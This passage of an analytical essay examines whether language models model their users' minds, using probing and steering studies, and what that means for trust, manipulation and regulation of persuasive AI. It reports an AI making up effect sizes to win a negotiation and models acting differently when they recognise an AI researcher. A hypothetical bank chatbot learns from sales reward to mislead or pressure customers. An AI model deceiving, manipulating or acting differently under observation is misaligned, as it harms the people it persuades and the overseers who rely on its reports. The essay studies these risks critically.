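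Research on how models represent their users began with traits rather than beliefs. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, using thousands of conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The best probes identified these traits with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards one trait or its opposite, and GPT-4 correctly judged which answer suited which user for at least 93 per cent of the questions on every trait. In one example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed that there were no direct flights after the researchers pushed its activations towards a low social class.

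High accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had worked out anything about its user. Garg compared four well-known probing claims, including one about users' demographics, with what can be predicted from the text alone. Some held up, but the text largely explained others. The interventions are better evidence, but pushing activations towards "poor" may work much as adding the word "cheap" to the question would. The answers show that the model can respond to such a signal, but not that it had formed one from the conversation.

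In a follow-up, *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on introductions in which users sometimes stated their background and sometimes only hinted at it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes of this type transfer to real conversations. Probes trained on explicit introductions scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar introductions, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what models inferred from natural conversations. How a model represents a user who says "I'm a college graduate" is apparently a poor guide to how it represents a graduate who never mentions it.

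Holmov and colleagues therefore started from the model's own answers about its user. After a conversation, they asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including the user's mood, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. They then trained a small adapter to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy of the model that hadn't been given the conversation. They adjusted the adapter until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Finally, they changed the 128 numbers to represent a different user and checked whether the answers changed too.

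In Llama-3.1-8B, 78 per cent of the answers switched to the new value. Pushing the ordinary activations by the same amount switched 21 per cent, and a random push switched 13 per cent. The edits also changed what the model wrote, such as which film it recommended. Altering the user's apparent intentions changed how often the model refused requests.

These results are closer to what a persuader needs, since knowing whether someone prefers statistics or anecdotes would help in choosing an argument. But the researchers had trained the adapter to produce answers about the user, so its success partly reflects that training. When they changed one attribute, answers about the other twelve also switched 37 per cent of the time. Most of the attributes are lasting traits or general attitudes, not beliefs about the subject under discussion.

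According to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), language models' internal estimates of a user's expertise vary with irrelevant facts such as the user's social class, and these estimates affect how the models behave in other tasks.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied how eight models keep track of what a user wants in conversations about practical requests, such as a booking. Just before a model acted, they could read from its activations which kinds of request were active, but the exact details were easier to read at the point where the user had mentioned them. When a user changed a detail, both the old and new versions remained readable, and interventions showed that both influenced what the model did next. If a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then for an expensive one instead, the model is still partly responding to the first request.

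A persuader with this weakness would keep arguing from desires its listener had given up. Dokme and Heck also built a controller that uses probes to correct the model's actions. Averaged over five models, it raised the share of exactly correct database queries from 32 to 62 per cent. The models' activations therefore contained information that would have improved their actions, but the models weren't using it well.

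### Inside a persuasive conversation

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes to estimate whether the listener has been persuaded, which strategy the persuader is using, and what personality the listener has. In artificial conversations, signs of successful persuasion appeared only in the last one or two turns, while in conversations between people they peaked around the middle. Simulated listeners seem to be persuaded at a different point in the conversation than people are, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from them.

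Researchers can use the probes to analyse large numbers of conversations with little compute, but the probes don't show how a persuader chooses what to say. When people are talking to each other, the researchers record the activations of a model that only processes the transcript. Those activations may encode that a listener is wavering even if the model can't use that information when it takes part in a conversation itself.

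*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tried to connect a model's representations of mental states to what it writes. The researchers recorded activations while a model read a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion, put them into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each speaker believed, wanted and intended. The copy did best with activations from the first few layers, and the researchers concluded that theory of mind is mainly in those layers.

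That conclusion is doubtful. In the negotiations, activations from layer 0 of Llama-3-8B let the second copy identify the first speaker's desires 37 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent at layer 2 and 40 per cent for the unmodified model. Layer 0 is the start of processing, where the activations contain little more than the words. The second copy may therefore have received the text in another form and worked out the desires itself.

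In the next stage, Li and colleagues trained the early layers so that the second copy would give the correct answers about beliefs, desires and intentions. They then had the trained model write the next turn of the conversation. Human judges rated, from 0 to 1, how well its negotiating turns reflected the other side's mental states. The original Llama model scored 0.165 and the trained model scored 0.485. Training adapters in the early layers and throughout the second copy on the same questions raised the score to only 0.310. Training a model to represent mental states can evidently improve what it writes. But the training changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show that a particular belief led to a particular sentence.

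### Giving the persuader a model of its listener

Han and colleagues' method, ToMAP, gives the persuader a model of the listener in words, as the list of objections and attitudes described earlier, so the researchers don't have to find one inside the network. They can see exactly what the persuader is given, and they can remove it. The trained persuader did worse without the list, so it was using the list.

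Han and colleagues report that their small Qwen persuader was 39 per cent more effective than GPT-4o, moving listeners by an average of 17.5 points compared with 12.5, though GPT-4o had no special training for the task. The same small model reached 14.6 points when they trained it by reward without the model of the listener, so the listener model accounts for about 3 points. Adding the listener model to a second small persuader, based on Llama 3.2, raised the average from 21.8 to 24.4.

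The listeners were all language models, with instructions to start out opposed to the claim. They rated their agreement with both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4. If $s$ and $s'$ are the two ratings, the listener's agreement is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s - s'}{8}.$$

Using both ratings guards against a listener that agrees with everything, since equal ratings always give 0.5, but it doesn't make the listener respond as a person would. Han and colleagues note that language models and people largely agree when judging whether an argument is persuasive, but a listener can rate an argument highly and keep her opinion. The part of ToMAP that estimates attitudes also learned from simulated listeners, so it might be less accurate with people.

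*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) describes a more detailed model of the listener, with short descriptions of what she believes, wants and intends, and numbers for how receptive, committed and positive she is. The system updates this model during the conversation. One component estimates her state to calculate the reward, but the persuader sees only a second component's estimate, so it can't simply learn to exploit the first. The system represents beliefs and desires separately, as a causal theory of mind requires. Researchers could test whether it also combines them correctly by editing one description and leaving the rest unchanged.

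### The experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test whether an ordinary persuader uses a causal model of its listener by finding its representation of one of her beliefs or desires, changing that representation, and checking whether its next message changes as a causal model predicts. In the earlier example with three proposals, a persuader trying to get a listener who likes safety to choose A should tell her that A increases speed and that C reduces safety.

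If researchers changed the persuader's activations to represent the listener as disliking safety, but left the conversation unchanged, the persuader should stop mentioning C's effect on safety, because it would predict that this fact makes C more attractive to her. If they also instructed it to promote C instead of A, it should mention the fact again. A stock reply to people who dislike safety wouldn't produce both changes.

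Changing a belief should have a different effect. If the activations represent her as liking safety but already knowing that C reduces it, the persuader again doesn't need to mention that fact. But it should now predict that it will win by telling her about A's speed, whereas with a listener who dislikes safety it should predict a tie at best. The researchers would therefore have to ask the persuader what it predicts she will choose, as well as read its message. The table shows how they might interpret the results.

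| After changing the represented desire | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Predictions about her change and the message changes to fit, including under the new goal | The persuader uses a causal model |
| Predictions change but the message doesn't | It has a causal model but doesn't use it to persuade |
| The message switches to a stock argument but predictions don't change to match | It relies on associations |
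| Nothing changes | It is a generic persuader, or the researchers changed the wrong thing |

The last row would be the hardest to interpret. The listener's words would still be in the conversation, so the persuader might recover her real attitude from them, much as the models in Dokme and Heck's study continued to respond to earlier requests. Researchers would have to try the edit at different layers and positions, and check that a random change of the same size had no similar effect. They would also have to check whether editing the persuader's representation of her attitude to safety had altered its representation of her in general, as many of Holmov and colleagues' edits did.

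An intervention's effect can also change as a conversation develops. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations in a fixed direction changed its answers about chakras one way in an empty conversation and the opposite way after a long one. A direction found with short test questions might therefore make a persuader in a long conversation treat its listener as liking safety when the researchers intended the opposite.

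As of October 2026, no published study appears to have reversed a single belief that a model attributes to its user and tested whether the model's next message changes as predicted. CoSToM comes closest, because it alters representations of beliefs and desires and then examines persuasive dialogue, but it doesn't run this test on a single belief. Prakash and colleagues made changes that precise, but to a model's representations of characters in stories. Holmov and colleagues changed how a model represents its user, but not how it represents the user's beliefs about a disputed question.

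DeepSeek-R1 would be a good subject. Anyone can download it, and its success in REVEALED games shows that its messages often fit what the listener knows and values. Outsiders can't do the experiment on o3 or on the Claude and GPT models that beat the debaters, because their developers don't release the networks, so they have to rely on behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *user awareness in frontier models* and found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. Only someone with access to such a model's activations could find out what it represents about that researcher's beliefs.

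## What follows for trust in persuasive AI

### Feeling understood

Suppose Ruth, who is 61, asks her bank's chatbot what to do with her savings. The chatbot replies that she must be anxious about losing the money she saved over thirty years, then recommends one of the bank's funds. Ruth feels understood and is inclined to take the advice.

Ruth assumes that the chatbot has worked out what is on her mind and that it will use this for her benefit. Either assumption could be wrong. A generic persuader would make the same remark to every customer, because most savers fear losses. An associative one might make it because customers who mention retirement have tended to invest after hearing it. If Ruth's worry is that her brother will ask to borrow the money, both would have missed it. A causal persuader might infer this worry and still recommend the fund that earns the bank the most.

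How understood people feel is also a poor measure of how well a system models them. In the experiments with debaters, listeners felt less understood by the same AI when it had to slow down and write less.

### Trusting and relying

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. People who trust someone accept that this person could harm them but are confident it won't happen, so they can feel betrayed if it does. People can also keep relying on others they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, they may still buy food at the local shop because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners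 and the shopkeeper to protect his profits.

Someone can show good will without understanding the other person in detail. Baier imagines a stranger in a library who shoves her out of the way of toppling books. The stranger only has to know that people prefer not to be hit by books. But reasonable trust requires good grounds for expecting good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. If the bank's chatbot says whatever has sold funds to similar customers, Ruth has good grounds for expecting indifference, because what it says doesn't depend on how things turn out for her.

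Many later philosophers have looked for something other than good will to distinguish trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a prominent alternative from Jones, McGeer and Pettit. In their view, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. They can do this only if they are aware that the person is counting on them.

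A persuader that does not represent its listener can't meet this standard. Ruth's dependence on the chatbot consists of what she believes and plans: she thinks it has compared all the funds for her, and she doesn't plan to check. An associative persuader might have learned to answer more carefully when customers write "I'm relying on you", but it would not take that care with a customer who relied on it without saying so. A persuader that has a causal model of its listener but doesn't use it when persuading also fails. It could correctly predict whether Ruth will check if asked, but her dependence would not affect what it tells her.

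A causal persuader can take Ruth's dependence into account, but it may exploit it. If it predicts that she won't look up the fees, that prediction could lead it either to tell her about them or to leave them out. So on this view a system needs a causal theory of mind to be trustworthy, but having one is far from enough, since confidence tricksters have one too.

Other accounts, including Baier's and Hawley's, don't require the trusted party to know about the trust. For Hawley, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, being trustworthy means keeping one's commitments, whatever one's motives. The bank has commitments to Ruth under its contract and the law, so she can trust it to provide a chatbot that doesn't mislead her. It is harder to see how the chatbot could have commitments of its own, since nobody can hold it to them.

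*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He fears that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He was writing about systems for specific tasks, before chatbots could discuss almost anything, but greater fluency doesn't refute his argument. If Ruth loses money and feels betrayed by the chatbot, she may forget that the bank chose to use it.

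### Whether reliability is enough

One could reply that Ruth only needs good advice, and that she can judge from the chatbot's track record whether she is likely to get it, without trusting the chatbot in any of these ways. People rely on lifts and calculators in the same way. Some theorists define trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, though Ryan regards this as a definition of reliance.

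Suppose that good advice would gain Ruth an amount $B$, compared with leaving her money where it is, and that bad advice would lose her an amount $L$. If $p$ is the chance that the advice is good for her, following it pays on average when

$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

Ruth could gain £2,000 from good advice or lose £8,000 from bad advice, so the advice has to be good at least 80 per cent of the time for her not to lose money on average. Suppose the chatbot advises 95 per cent of ordinary customers well but only 40 per cent of those with unusual needs, who make up one customer in twenty. It then advises about 92 per cent of all customers well, and Ruth would follow its advice if that were all she knew. But if she is one of the unusual customers, following it will cost her £4,000 on average.

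So even someone who cares only about reliability has a reason to ask whether a system models its listener. An associative system's record with ordinary customers is a poor guide to how it will treat an unusual one. Ruth could ask for its record with people like her, but there won't be one if her combination of beliefs and desires is rare enough.

Ruth also needs to know what the chatbot is reliable at, since it may be very reliable at getting customers to buy funds. The philosopher Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when they want to keep a relationship going and so make the other person's interests part of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women working for him well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. It is in their interest that he not see them that way, but he can ignore that interest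 as long as they don't find out. Similarly, a bank that wants to keep Ruth as a customer has a reason to protect her interests where she would notice neglect, but less reason to mention a slightly higher annual fee.

Baier's shoppers could rely on the shop because of the guards and the shopkeeper's profits. Independent checks and penalties could let Ruth rely on the chatbot in the same way, even if it has no good will. For financial advice, I would settle for reliability that outsiders have checked, as long as "reliability" means that the advice serves customers, including those with unusual needs.

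### Manipulation without a model of the listener

Whether an associative persuader can manipulate Ruth depends on how manipulation is defined. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses. An associative persuader doesn't seem to meet this definition, because it doesn't represent Ruth's weaknesses and so can hardly intend to exploit them, although the people who deploy it might. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. He finds neither in many cases where algorithms choose what people see online, and concludes that these cases shouldn't be called manipulation.

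In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of requiring manipulation to be hidden. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would be manipulating him only if the buyer failed to notice. Governments might then teach buyers to be more alert instead of restraining salesmen.

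In Klenk's account, someone manipulates if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he renamed it indifference, because "careless" suggests laziness and manipulators often plan carefully. He also replaced the manipulator's intention in the definition with the function of the influence. A video recommender whose function is to keep people watching can therefore manipulate them even if nobody intended it to.

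An associative persuader that sells funds meets Klenk's definition of manipulation. It sends the message with the highest success rate for customers like Ruth, regardless of whether the message shows her a reason to invest. The causal persuader described earlier also sends the message most likely to succeed, and it predicts Ruth's beliefs and desires only to find that message. Both therefore manipulate on Klenk's account, which depends on how a persuader chooses its messages and not on whether it has a theory of mind.

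The account also covers persuaders that give good reasons. Klenk discusses a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election, and he counts her as manipulative. The version of GPT-4o that picked the replies most likely to change participants' opinions is in a similar position, because it would have told sentimental stories if they had worked better than facts.

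Many people will find this too strict. A voter who hears true and relevant arguments has what she needs to decide, whatever the politician's motives. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation on his definition, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, since parents manipulate small children all the time. He also acknowledges that his definition may classify too many AI systems as manipulative. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it in regulation, because the definition would not distinguish a persuader that misleads Ruth from one that sells her a suitable fund.

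In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) instead distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive them. This matches the ordinary use of the words, but an AI that persuades by quantity is hard to classify as either. The AI that beat the debaters made a new checkable claim about every 23 seconds, so a listener could inspect any one of them but not all.

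### Incentives and intentions

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four features that a definition of manipulation might include, without proposing a single definition. It focuses mainly on systems that learn to manipulate even though their designers never wanted them to.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward in training. Suppose the bank rewards its chatbot for sales. The chatbot's message affects what Ruth believes about the fund, her belief affects whether she invests, and her investment brings the reward:

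$$\text{message} \rightarrow \text{belief} \rightarrow \text{investment} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

Training therefore favours messages that give customers whatever beliefs lead them to invest, true or false. The chatbot doesn't need to represent those beliefs for this to happen. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on human approval creates a similar incentive, and that this may explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

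A system may not act on an incentive, for example if it has had too little training. So Carroll and colleagues also consider intent, which they attribute to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that having intent in this sense does not imply having a theory of mind. A persuader that plans several messages ahead, but predicts customers' choices directly from what it says to them, could therefore intend to influence Ruth without representing her mind.

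One way to test for intent is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Researchers could tell the bank's chatbot that reassurance no longer makes customers invest, and check whether it tries something else. They would have to run this test before the chatbot had spoken to any of the changed customers, because even a system that persuades by habit will eventually stop using an approach that no longer earns rewards.

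These distinctions are more useful for oversight than deciding whether the chatbot "really" manipulates. A bank can change an incentive by rewarding something other than sales, even if it doesn't know whether its chatbot has intentions.

### Does a persuader that doesn't care about truth talk "bullshit"?

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes a related charge, that language models produce text that resembles human writing with no concern for whether it is accurate. The paper draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. It calls the models' output "soft bullshit"; "hard bullshit" would also require an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and colleagues prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false statements,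 because a hallucinating person is trying to perceive the world and failing.

The description fits o3's behaviour in MindGames when it made up sizes for the effects to put its own proposal ahead.

But the word "bullshit" may attribute more of a mind to a language model than "hallucination" does. We blame people for not caring about the truth because they could have cared. If bullshit is just any output made without concern for the truth, then a random number generator produces it too.

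There is also evidence that truth affects what models write. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average accuracy of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Another language model did the fact-checking, so the exact figures are uncertain. But GPT-4o could hardly have improved this much without some information about which claims were true.

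Without the instruction, only 4.5 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were clearly false when it argued against conspiracy theories. So it had information about what was true, and how much it used that information depended on its instructions and which side it was arguing. "Bullshit" fairly describes some of its arguments for conspiracy theories, but not everything it writes.

Accurate statements can still leave a listener with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a traveller about recent crashes to keep her off a plane. To avoid misleading people, a persuader has to consider what they will conclude from what it tells them, and an associative persuader doesn't do this.

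### The risks of each kind of persuader

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells Ruth, truthfully, that the fund hasn't had a losing year since 2012, and she concludes that it can't lose money. She is as mistaken as she would be if the chatbot had lied. But an associative persuader may make that statement only because similar customers invested after hearing it. It has no estimate of what she will believe, so it isn't deceiving her in the usual sense, which requires an intention to make someone believe what one thinks is false.

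An associative persuader is also unlikely to notice the mistake. It could learn to explain itself when customers write "I don't understand", but Ruth thinks she understands, so she has no reason to write that. A causal persuader can infer from what it has told her that she may take the fund's record as a guarantee. If it aims to inform her, it can add that the fund could still fall.

If the persuader aims to sell, it can leave her mistake uncorrected and look for other mistakes, or for pressures that would work on her. If it works out that she dreads an argument with her brother, it might mention that withdrawals from the fund take ninety days, which would give her an excuse not to lend him money. That excuse could be a real advantage for her, or a way to get her to overlook the fees. A better model of the listener makes a persuader more useful to her or more dangerous, depending on its aim.

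Tailoring added little on average in the largest persuasion trial, but a small average effect can still matter. Suppose tailoring raises a fraudster's success rate from one target in a thousand to three in a thousand. That triples the number of victims, yet most trials couldn't detect a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

Pressure on particular people is also harder to discover than a common mistake. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations chosen at random. If a stock phrase misleads one customer in fifty, they are almost certain to come across examples. If a causal persuader puts unusual pressure on one customer in 10,000, the chance that they will see even one case is

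$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

However, the stock phrase could do more harm in total. Among ten million customers, it would mislead 200,000, while the causal persuader would put unusual pressure on 1,000. An associative persuader is therefore not necessarily safer, even though its mistakes are easier to find.

### Measuring persuasion and theory of mind separately

A low score on a theory of mind test doesn't show that a model is a weak persuader. In the HIDDEN games, for example, o3 failed with the scripted listener but did well with people. Strong persuasion also doesn't show that a model can work out what a particular person believes and wants.

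Evaluators therefore have to measure how persuasive a model is separately from how well it infers people's mental states. They also need to know whether it uses what it can infer about a listener when choosing what to say.

Google DeepMind (2026) makes another useful separation in its research on manipulation, between efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how well manipulation works when a model attempts it, and propensity is how often the model attempts it. Suppose a model uses a manipulative tactic in a share $q$ of its conversations, and the tactic raises the chance that the listener ends up with a false belief by $\Delta$. In $N$ conversations, it will mislead about

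$$N \times q \times \Delta$$

extra people. A model that rarely uses an effective tactic, with $q$ at 1 per cent and $\Delta$ at 20 percentage points, will mislead 2,000 extra people in a million conversations. One that uses a feeble tactic 30 per cent of the time, with $\Delta$ at 1 percentage point, will mislead 3,000. A test of efficacy alone would rank them the wrong way round.

### Developers' frameworks

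Some AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings the company has identified. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests include human participants.

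The definition concerns what a model can do to people's beliefs and behaviour, and doesn't mention theory of mind. That fits the evidence, since a generic persuader could have large effects. In March 2026, Google DeepMind still called the level "exploratory". It also described a study in which researchers measured participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to a comparison condition without AI, an AI condition with explicit steering, or an AI condition with non-explicit steering. They then measured participants' attitudes again, tested their behaviour and debriefed them.

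Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That category suits a political campaign or a fraudster who sets out to use a model against people better than it suits the bank's chatbot, which might learn to mislead customers because sales bring reward, although nobody at the bank wanted it to. Measuring a model's propensity to manipulate could help to catch such cases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

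OpenAI moved in the other direction and stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind introduced its level. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium" in it. When OpenAI removed the category, it said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

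That decision is defensible, since the measured effects on political opinion are moderate and fade over time. Simon adds that persuaders must first get people's attention, which is harder outside an experiment. But rules against political campaigning don't measure how persuasive a model is, which developers can find out only by testing it on people.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

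The words "or the effect" matter for associative persuaders because a regulator need not show that anyone had the objective of distorting Ruth's behaviour if the chatbot had that effect. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm, and that such harm can be financial.

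The word "purposefully", however, suggests that somebody, or the system itself, must have had a purpose in using the technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the law, proposes to address this with the notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues use. Under that notion, a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a human does, as long as it manipulates systematically to bring about an outcome. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also recognise that systems can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback.

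The same choice arises in other areas of law. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also note that American courts treat proof of intent as important evidence even where the law on deceptive trading doesn't require it. An associative persuader would leave little evidence of that kind, since it has no plan to give Ruth a particular false belief.

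Persuasion alone is legal, and under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Ruth would still have to prove that the remark about the fund's record was a manipulative or deceptive technique, that it appreciably impaired her ability to decide, and that she would otherwise have kept her savings where they were. One customer can rarely show what she would have done otherwise. A regulator could get better evidence from a trial in which some customers talk to the chatbot, others read a plain description of the fund, and both groups then say whether they think the fund can lose money.
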